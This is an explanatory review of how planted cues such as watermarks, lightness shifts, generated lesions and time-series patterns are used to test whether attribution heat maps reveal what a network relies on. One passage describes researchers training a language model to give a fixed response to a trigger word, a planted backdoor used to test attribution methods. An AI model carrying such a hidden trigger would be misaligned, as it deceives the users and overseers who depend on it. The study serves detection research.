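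The AUC of the networks trained on the predictive set fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the label, so these networks were relying on the watermark. The drop cannot be due to unfamiliar images, because the networks had seen both animals with and without the watermark in training. On clean images the AUC fell less, to 0.86, probably because it depends only on how the images rank. If no image has a watermark, every score shifts towards "cat" and the order changes little, whereas watermarks on a random half change it more.

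The watermark only partly predicted the label, unlike the cues in the bird photographs. Its presence multiplies the odds of a dog by four, and its absence divides them by four. An ideal network would still go by the animal whenever the rest of the picture favoured one species by more than four to one. We therefore can't say what share of the attribution the watermark should get, only that the share should be larger for networks that rely on the watermark than for those that don't.

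### Measuring importance in the watermark

Clark and colleagues measured the relative importance of the watermarked area (RIW), which is the average absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels divided by the average over the whole image. An RIW of 1 means that the watermark's share of the attribution equals its share of the pixels. The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, so an RIW of 2 is an attribution share of 24%, and a heat map with all its attribution on the watermark would have an RIW of about 8.3.

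They calculated the RIW for every test image with and without the watermark, using five attribution methods at their default settings. The methods were Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), and deconvolution. LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. Deconvolution passes the output score back through the network and keeps only the positive signals at each layer.

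They also made two sets of maps without a network. One was the images' own pixel values, and the other was the output of a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself.

The researchers compared four possible explanations for a high RIW and allowed for a fifth outcome in which none fits or several act together.

| What drives attribution | Expected result |
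|---|---|
| Information about the label | Much higher RIW for networks trained on the predictive set |
| Suppression (the network uses the watermark to correct the pixels underneath) | Higher RIW for the balanced set than for the clean set |
| Novelty | High RIW only for networks that never saw the watermark in training |
| Conspicuousness | High RIW whenever the watermark is visible, whatever the training |

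### What the heat maps followed

The results fit conspicuousness best. Without the watermark, the average RIW was between 0.97 and 1.24 for every method and training set. The next table gives the averages for cat photographs with the watermark. Those for dogs were slightly lower.

| Trained on | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive set | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
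| Balanced set | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Clean set | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

The edge detector scored 1.79 on the same photographs, about the same as most of the methods scored for networks trained on the balanced set. Across all three training sets, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variance in RIW (measured by R²). Whether the network had trained on the predictive or the balanced set explained only 2% to 3%. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied from image to image.

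Someone who sees a heat map from a single network cannot tell whether an RIW of 1.8 means that the network relies on the watermark. This is a serious problem for the usual practice of looking for shortcuts in heat maps. But the 3% figure makes the methods look worse than they are, because the calculation includes the images without watermarks.

Suppose that every image without a watermark scored exactly 1, and that with LRP-αβ every watermarked image scored 2.11 for one kind of network and 1.77 for the other. One watermarked image would always be enough to identify the kind of network. Yet the training set would explain only about 3% of the variance, because the gap between images with and without watermarks is much larger than the gap between the two kinds of network.

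The real scores overlap, but not completely. Judging by the published standard errors, when scores are averaged over five networks, the gap between 2.11 and 1.77 is about one standard deviation across cat photographs. For Integrated Gradients, the gap is about 0.7 standard deviations. Clark and colleagues' claim that the methods have "next to no ability" to separate informative from uninformative watermarks is therefore too strong.

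Conspicuousness also cannot explain why the networks trained on the clean set had the highest scores. All three kinds of network were tested on the same images, so a method that responded only to the image would give them the same RIW. The researchers accept that novelty plays some part. Some of this attribution may be correct, because the watermark affected these networks' output even though they had never learned anything from it. Adding watermarks to half the test images lowered their AUC from 0.90 to 0.87.

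The same doubt applies to the networks trained on the balanced set. Their AUC hardly depended on the watermark, but individual predictions could have changed in both directions without changing the AUC much. The researchers had both versions of every test image, so they could have counted how many predictions the watermark changed.

### Brightness as a large number

To separate the effect of brightness from that of sharp edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 1 was darkest and 0 lightest. The pictures were the same and the networks were about as accurate, but some of the heat maps changed completely. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the RIW for all three kinds of network. With Integrated Gradients, it lowered the RIW for two and made no visible difference for the third. Deconvolution, LRP-αβ and the edge detector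 still highlighted the watermark.

Much of the reversal comes from how the scores are calculated. Suppose a method multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. A pale pixel with a value of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.1 then scores 0.09. On the reversed scale, the pixel's value is 0.1 and an equivalent network has a gradient of −0.1 there, so the score is −0.01. The pixel affects the prediction just as much, but its score is a ninth as large in magnitude. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero has the same weakness, because zero means black on one scale and white on the other.

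So part of the apparent bias towards conspicuous things is a bias towards pixels far from the baseline. The plain gradient would only change sign. Clark and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, GradCAM or LIME, so their results cover only some of the methods that Zhou and colleagues tried on the birds.

A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures. It used 15,000 photographs each of animals and vehicles, encoded as hue, lightness and saturation. In the predictive set, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Networks trained on the predictive set had an AUC of 0.97 on new images of the same kind but only 0.64 on balanced ones, a much larger drop than with the watermark.

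Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more of the attribution in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whichever set the network had trained on. Darkness predicted animals as strongly as lightness predicted vehicles, so a faithful method should have given the lightness values more importance in both. Only deconvolution did this, and it correctly did so only for the networks trained on the predictive set. The effect was slight, though, and deconvolution had done no better than the other methods with watermarks.

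### Evidence from other comparisons

*Feature salience* appears to have no published reply or direct replication. Its networks had only three convolutional layers, and the researchers used default settings instead of tuning each method. However, several other studies have compared networks that use a visible cue with networks that do not.

Adebayo and colleagues did this with their hospital tags, comparing heat maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. They tested networks that relied on the tag and normal networks that did not. Across four methods and three tasks, heat maps from the networks that relied on the tag matched the ideal map better in 11 of 12 comparisons, by between 0.01 and 0.21 on the SSIM similarity scale. The exception was the plain gradient on photographs of dog breeds, where the normal network scored 0.76 and the network that relied on the tag scored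 0.71. The plain gradient does not multiply by pixel values, so such multiplication cannot be the only cause of false alarms.

The similarity scale is a weak measure. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) found that artificial heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map. They therefore measured instead whether a classifier could learn to tell from a heat map if the network behind it relied on a cue. They trained the classifier on Integrated Gradients maps from 140 networks, half of which relied on the cue, and tested it on maps from 60 others.

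On simple drawings of shapes, the classifier was right for 72% to 83% of the maps, depending on the cue. On rendered 3D shapes, it was right for 99% to 100%, and it did almost as well on images that contained no cue and came from classes the cue had never marked. Those images had no cue to stand out, so the heat maps must contain other traces of what the network had learned. People could not see these traces, and a person looking for a shortcut does not have 140 networks with known answers to learn from.

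Yang and Kim ran the opposite kind of test, with a visible cue that had almost no effect. They adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it to a scene barely changed any of the network's outputs, though the dog remained clearly visible. Most methods, including Integrated Gradients, still gave that area much more attribution when the dog was present in over 80% of images, while the plain gradient and GradCAM did so less often. Parts of the dog may have pushed the output in opposite directions and cancelled out, in which case some of the attribution was correct.

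Other results show that some attribution methods do not highlight a mark just because it is conspicuous. In the test with a white corner square in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the heat map rarely peaked on the corner for a network that had never trained with the square, unlike the heat map for the network that had learned the shortcut.

The case that Clark and colleagues set out to re-examine is also supported by experiments that changed the images, not just by a heat map. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation on a classifier of everyday photographs and found that it identified horses by a source tag in the corner, which about a fifth of the horse pictures had. Cutting out the tag weakened the classifier's decision, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed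 the answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same photographs hardly reacted to the removal of the tag, and its heat map highlighted the horse and rider, even though the tag was equally visible in both cases. These results come from selected examples.

A method that scores whole concepts can also pass this kind of test. *ICON decomposition* (2026) planted a microscope artefact in pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer, and found that the artefact's importance score rose with the network's reliance on it. The score for a timestamp that appeared in no training image stayed near zero, even in test sets where the timestamp nearly always accompanied the artefact.

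### A control network for relabelled data

In relabelled data, high accuracy proves that a network uses the cue, but a high attribution share does not prove that the method has detected that use, because an edge detector would also give a watermark a high score. By contrast, the peripheral blur in the bird photographs removes edges, so a method that favours edges would attribute too little to the blurred region, however much the network relied on it.

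The remedy is a control network trained on images that contain the same cue, but with labels that the cue does not predict. For watermarked cats, LRP-αβ gave an RIW 0.34 higher for networks trained on the predictive set than for those trained on the balanced set, which is the right direction. But the RIW for the predictive set was 1.07 lower than for the clean set, so a researcher with only the clean control would conclude that the method had failed completely. Bastings and colleagues had networks trained on reviews without their special tokens, but these could serve only as this weaker kind of control.

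A control trained on random labels and randomly added watermarks would have nothing to learn, so one solution is to plant two cues. For each photograph, the researcher tosses one coin to decide whether to add a watermark and another to decide whether to add a stripe of coloured noise. The researcher then trains one network to detect the watermark and another to detect the noise, using the same images. Each cue is the only useful evidence for one network and irrelevant to the other. Yang and Kim's main dataset follows the same principle, with one network trained to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

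High accuracy also limits how much the control can rely on the watermark. If the noise network is given each photograph with and without the watermark, and the noise is unchanged, the correct answer is the same both times. Whenever the prediction changes, one of the two must therefore be wrong. If the network's error rate is *e*, the watermark can change at most 2*e* of its predictions, which is 2% at an accuracy of 99%. This limit is much looser for the cat and dog networks. An AUC of 0.89 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 80%, at which the watermark could change up to 40% of the predictions.

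The method's score is the difference between the watermark's attribution shares for the two networks. An edge detector scores zero because it produces the same map for both. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* makes a similar comparison for shortcuts that nobody planted. It ranks the regions of an image by attribution for the network under test and compares this ranking with those for two other networks. One is trained on balanced data, and the other is trained to predict the sensitive attribute that may underlie the shortcut.

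## What relabelling costs in realism

Planting two cues by coin toss gives a clean control, but the birds in the images then don't help a network predict the label. In practice, networks usually need the rest of the image. The pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues studied could use both the hospital and the lungs, so a faithful heat map would have to divide the attribution between them. Such differences matter for a planted-cue test only if they change how attribution methods behave.

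### No natural features and no competition

At *r* = 0.5, learning to detect beaks or plumage doesn't help a network classify new images. An ordinary bird classifier detects many such features, and a method that wrongly assigns a little attribution to each could obscure the cue. This is plausible but apparently untested. To test it, a researcher could train two networks at *r* = 0.5, one from random weights and one that already recognises birds, confirm that both follow the cue, and compare the share of attribution the cue receives in each.

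Relabelling also removes the other predictive features, which can hide errors in how a method divides credit. Suppose a network adds 3 points to its score for a watermark and 2 for the tissue. The watermark's correct share is 60%, but a faulty method that gives all the credit to the largest contribution would report 100%. At *r* = 0.5 the tissue contributes nothing, so the correct share is 100% and the faulty method passes the test.

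Competition between features causes errors in some networks. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) paired small artificial datasets with networks whose weights they set by hand. When the network added up weighted features, Integrated Gradients and a sampling version of SHAP made no errors. When some features could cancel others, the two methods had mean squared errors of 0.175 and 0.055 respectively. Cancellation reduces the gradients inside the network to zero, so a gradient-based method gives neither feature any credit. In trained networks, Integrated Gradients had a lower error of 0.060. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the conflict over many units.

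They also trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When the backgrounds predicted nothing, three attribution methods applied to a convolutional network put about 95% of their attribution inside the shape. When the backgrounds also helped predict the label, this fell to between 50% and 53%. The lower figures may be correct, because the network could use the background to predict the label.

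At *r* = 0.5 a planted cue is also independent of everything else in the image, whereas real artefacts often accompany other features. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on simulated tabular data, attribution methods generally became less faithful as features became more correlated. LIME's score fell by up to about 90% at a correlation of 0.99. Part of this drop may come from the faithfulness measure, which replaces a feature with a value predicted from the other features. If the prediction is almost perfect, the replacement hardly changes the output, however much the network uses that feature.

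### Easy tasks and crude cues

Spotting a watermark is much easier than diagnosing a disease, and an easy task can make a method look better than it is. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) tested ten methods on simulated images in seven settings. On average, the methods did reasonably well when the network's reasoning was simple, and clearly worse when the network had to combine several regions, for example to recognise a baseball bat from the hitter and the glove.

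*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) found a similar pattern with 20-feature tables where only five or six features determined the label. LIME's average rank correlation with the known answer was 0.70 on a linear task, the second highest of five methods. On two nonlinear tasks it was 0.36 and 0.23, the lowest of the five. A researcher who tested only on the linear task would have overrated LIME.

Planted cues are also crude. Clark and colleagues showed that several methods highlight a conspicuous watermark whether or not it predicts the label, so a method can score well on a planted cue just because the cue stands out.

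This kind of test can't be used for some real artefacts. In the X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, most image regions were each enough to identify the hospital. If a planted cue were spread out like that, the cue region would be the whole image, so every heat map would have an attribution share of 100%.

### Putting other evidence back

Keeping some of the original labels, as in the bird experiments with *r* above 0.5, means that the cue is no longer the only predictive information. But then there is no single correct share for the cue, and high accuracy guarantees a lower minimum level of reliance on it.

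Bastings and colleagues instead mixed relabelled reviews with ordinary ones. This kept a real task, but it meant that some attribution to ordinary words could be correct. Lee and colleagues built a similar test by training a language model with about a billion parameters to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt and to answer normally otherwise. A second version responded to the trigger more reliably but lost more of its ability on other tasks.

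For the more reliable version, a method that deletes one word at a time put all its attribution on the trigger. The sampling variant of SHAP gave the trigger 67%, LIME 37% and Integrated Gradients 4%. For the version that kept more of its ordinary ability, no method gave the trigger more than 8%, but the methods ranked in the same order.

Some of that fall may be correct, since this version responded to the trigger less reliably. The deletion method also had an advantage, because the model had been trained to behave differently when the trigger was absent. But the contrast shows how much the scores can depend on making the cue dominate the model, as relabelling at *r* = 0.5 does.

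### Shapes in crowded scenes

Another approach keeps the natural content uninformative but makes it harder to ignore. Domeniconi and colleagues did this with crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. They varied the colour, size, angle and position of the shapes, made some very small, and used different scenes for training and testing.

They inferred from the 99% test accuracy that their networks relied on the shapes, without changing the shapes to check. Here the inference is sound, because a network that ignored the shapes would be right only about 17% of the time if the six classes were equally common.

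A network may identify a triangle from its corners alone, so the accuracy does not show that it used every part of the shape. Domeniconi and colleagues compared heat maps with the whole shape using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. If a network used only a quarter of the shape's pixels, all equally, a perfectly faithful heat map would score 0.5. Empty shapes are also a problem, because a network may recognise an empty circle by its missing fill, and those pixels belong to the background.

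The crowded scenes are a harder setting than a plain background, but the cue is still the only information in them that predicts the label. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes.

### Lesions generated in healthy scans

A researcher can make the cue more realistic instead of changing its surroundings. In *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026) used two image generators to add lesions inside chosen boxes in brain scans of healthy young adults. One was trained on scans labelled only "healthy" or "pathological", against a second network that learned to distinguish its output from the pathological scans. The other was Stable Diffusion, a pretrained generator that they adapted to fill in a box. Both left every pixel outside the box unchanged.

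They measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images through features that a standard network extracts. Lower values mean more similar sets. The table gives the distance from the pathological scans. The two columns come from different set-ups and are not comparable.

| Compared with pathological scans | First generator | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy scans | 41.75 | 5.84 |
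| Scans with generated lesions | 41.69 | 7.61 |

By this measure, adding lesions brought the scans almost no closer to the pathological ones with the first generator, and took them slightly further away with the second. Wilming and colleagues point out that most of each image was unchanged healthy tissue, so the measure barely reflects how realistic the lesions are. They judged the lesions realistic by eye, although some had visible faults.

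Earlier researchers had made the "pathological" scans by inserting patches of smoothed noise into healthy scans, so the generators learned to imitate a planted cue rather than a disease. Wilming and colleagues say the next step is to use real pathology. They did not train a classifier on the generated scans or test any attribution method, so their study provides no evidence about reliance.

The method would still work well with random assignment. Because every scan starts out healthy, a researcher could toss a coin to decide whether to add a lesion to each one. The accuracy ceiling would be 50%, as with relabelling, and the cue would look more like something a doctor might see.

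The researcher would no longer know what the cue consists of. A network might detect the generator's characteristic texture, or the edge of the box, instead of the lesion. Using the same generator to fill a box in the other scans with healthy tissue would remove much of the difference in texture and edges between the two sets of scans.

### Patterns in time series

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used only synthetic data. Each series had 150 steps of random noise, with a raised level, pulse, wave or rising trend added in a window at a random position. In four datasets, this pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long. Two types of network reached at least 90% accuracy in all but one case, where accuracy was 72%.

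They scored three attribution methods in two ways. One score compared the attribution with the known window. The other, a deletion test, compared how much confidence the network lost when the steps with the highest attribution were replaced and when those with the lowest were replaced. Averaged over methods and networks, the window score was better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the deletion score was better for class 0 in six of them. The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

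Baer and colleagues conclude that deletion tests may not show whether attribution finds the right features. But they assumed that the networks used the whole window, and they acknowledge that a network might use only the points where the signal changes. A network might also recognise a short pattern by detecting that it stops. A faithful heat map could then highlight the noise just after the pattern, which the window score would count as an error.

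The deletion score has a different weakness here. Both classes contain a pattern, so deleting it leaves noise, which belongs to neither class. If a network labels noise as class 1, deletion can reverse its prediction only for class 0, so even a perfect heat map for class 1 would get a low score.

Standardising the data may also have spread the cue beyond the window. Baer and colleagues standardised the series before training. If they standardised each series separately, this would have shrunk the noise more in series with a stronger pattern. With a raised level in 60 of the 150 steps, the noise outside the window would have a standard deviation of about 0.90 in class 0 and 0.71 in class 1. A network could then classify many series correctly without using the steps inside the window.

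### What determined the label and what the network uses

This study compared heat maps with the feature that determined the label, which may differ from what the network used. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about the data, meaning the features responsible for the label, from ground truth about the network, meaning the features that influence its prediction, even if it learned the wrong rule.

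The distinction matters in Katakam's two nonlinear tasks, where random noise affected some of the labels. His tables show that the networks fitted all their training labels but were right only about 85% of the time on new data, so they had probably memorised some of the noise, perhaps using the irrelevant features. Katakam counts any attribution to those features as an error. The method he proposes filters out directions in which the gradient is usually weak, so it could score better by leaving out part of what the network does.

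Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure the second kind of ground truth by changing the input. They start from FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with removable parts such as beaks and wings. The importance of a part is the network's output with the part minus its output without it. The training data include birds with missing parts, so these images are not new to the network.

They turned the birds into silhouettes, and then into time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point on the outline. For a third test, they used tables with three features and lowered one feature at a time by a hundredth of its range. The next table shows how closely each method matched the measured importance, where 1 is a perfect match.

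| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | not tested | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |
| T-SHAP, two versions | not tested | 0.386, 0.424 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.784 |

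The gradient's near-perfect score on tables is unsurprising, because the test lowers a feature by a hundredth and measures the change, which is almost the definition of a gradient. The ranking on silhouettes depends on the measure. LIME came last in this comparison but first on another score, which tests whether a method separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones.

This approach measures what each network responds to instead of assuming it, so it works even for an inaccurate network, such as the time-series classifier, which had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) of only 0.63. But removing one part at a time misses redundant evidence, as with the OR function. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also accept that synthetic data may not capture the complexity of real data, and say their results should complement tests on real applications.

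### Whether rankings carry over to natural data

No published study seems to have tested directly whether the best method on planted data is also the best on natural data. Ranking methods on natural data requires knowing what the network used, and researchers began planting cues because they lacked that knowledge.

Katakam's study comes closest to showing a reversal between synthetic and real data. His method had the best rank correlation on all three synthetic tasks, but it came last of five on a census dataset and third on a dataset of credit-card defaults. The evidence is weak because he scored the methods differently in the two settings. On the synthetic tasks he scored individual explanations, while on the real data he averaged them, removed the top features and retrained the network. The best and worst methods on the real data also differed by less than 0.01, when typical scores were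 about 0.4.

The rankings of the methods also differed between the two real datasets. The top two methods on the census data were the bottom two on the credit data.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They ranked eight methods by deletion tests on several collections of photographs. Rankings correlated above 0.8 in only 5 of 18 comparisons between different collections with the same network design, and in 2 of 18 between different networks on the same collection.

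A correlation of 0.8 is a demanding threshold with eight methods, because the correlation falls to 0.76 if one method drops four places and the others keep their order. Deletion tests also have faults, which may differ between datasets. Still, if the ranking isn't stable across natural datasets, a ranking from planted data cannot match them all.

To make artificial data resemble a real dataset, Liu and colleagues simulated wines with the same correlations between 11 chemical measurements as in a real collection, and labelled them using the most similar real wines. Models trained on the simulated and real wines gave similar explanations for the same held-out real wines. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers one explanation method at a time and does not show that the methods would rank in the same order. Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and the availability of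 ground truth.

Researchers could test whether rankings from planted cues also hold for natural cues by using natural cues, such as the laterality markers on chest X-rays, that they have already changed to confirm that models use them. They could rank the methods by how well they reveal the markers, then compare this ranking with the one from a planted mark of similar size in the same images.

### Planted cues as unit tests

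The best defence of an unrealistic test is that it need not predict performance on real data. Programmers routinely use unit tests, which check one small part of a program on a case with a known answer. These tests can reveal faults but cannot show that the whole program works. Lee and colleagues defend their benchmark this way. They do not claim that it gives a definitive ranking, and they accept that results on hand-set networks may not represent real-world performance.

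Their benchmark exposed a fault in Captum, a popular software library for attribution. One test used features that add the same amount to the score of every class and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity on an input with its activity on a reference input, should therefore give them no importance, though nobody would have known this on natural data. With Captum's default settings, DeepLIFT's average error was 62.9 because the library applied a normalisation step at the wrong stage. Correcting this reduced the error to zero.

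Relabelled photographs can serve the same purpose. If a method misses a cue that controls at least 90% of a network's predictions, a developer has little reason to trust it to find a similar cue when natural evidence also affects the predictions. If the method finds the cue, the test shows only that it works for that cue, network and settings. Bastings and colleagues found that changing the baseline can be enough to spoil the result with Integrated Gradients.

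An explanation method's failure on a test is informative only if the method, rather than the network, is at fault. Baniecki and colleagues trained two equally accurate X-ray networks, and GradCAM hit the area marked by radiologists far more often for one than for the other. A researcher who had tested only the network with fewer hits might have wrongly blamed GradCAM. With a planted cue, a researcher can avoid this mistake by first flipping the cue and confirming that the predictions change.

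An artificial network can also make a method look worse than it would in practice. For example, Integrated Gradients made larger errors on cancelling features in networks with hand-set weights than in trained ones. A developer who runs such a test should therefore use the network design and training procedure of the real application, and a cue about as faint as the artefacts that might occur there.
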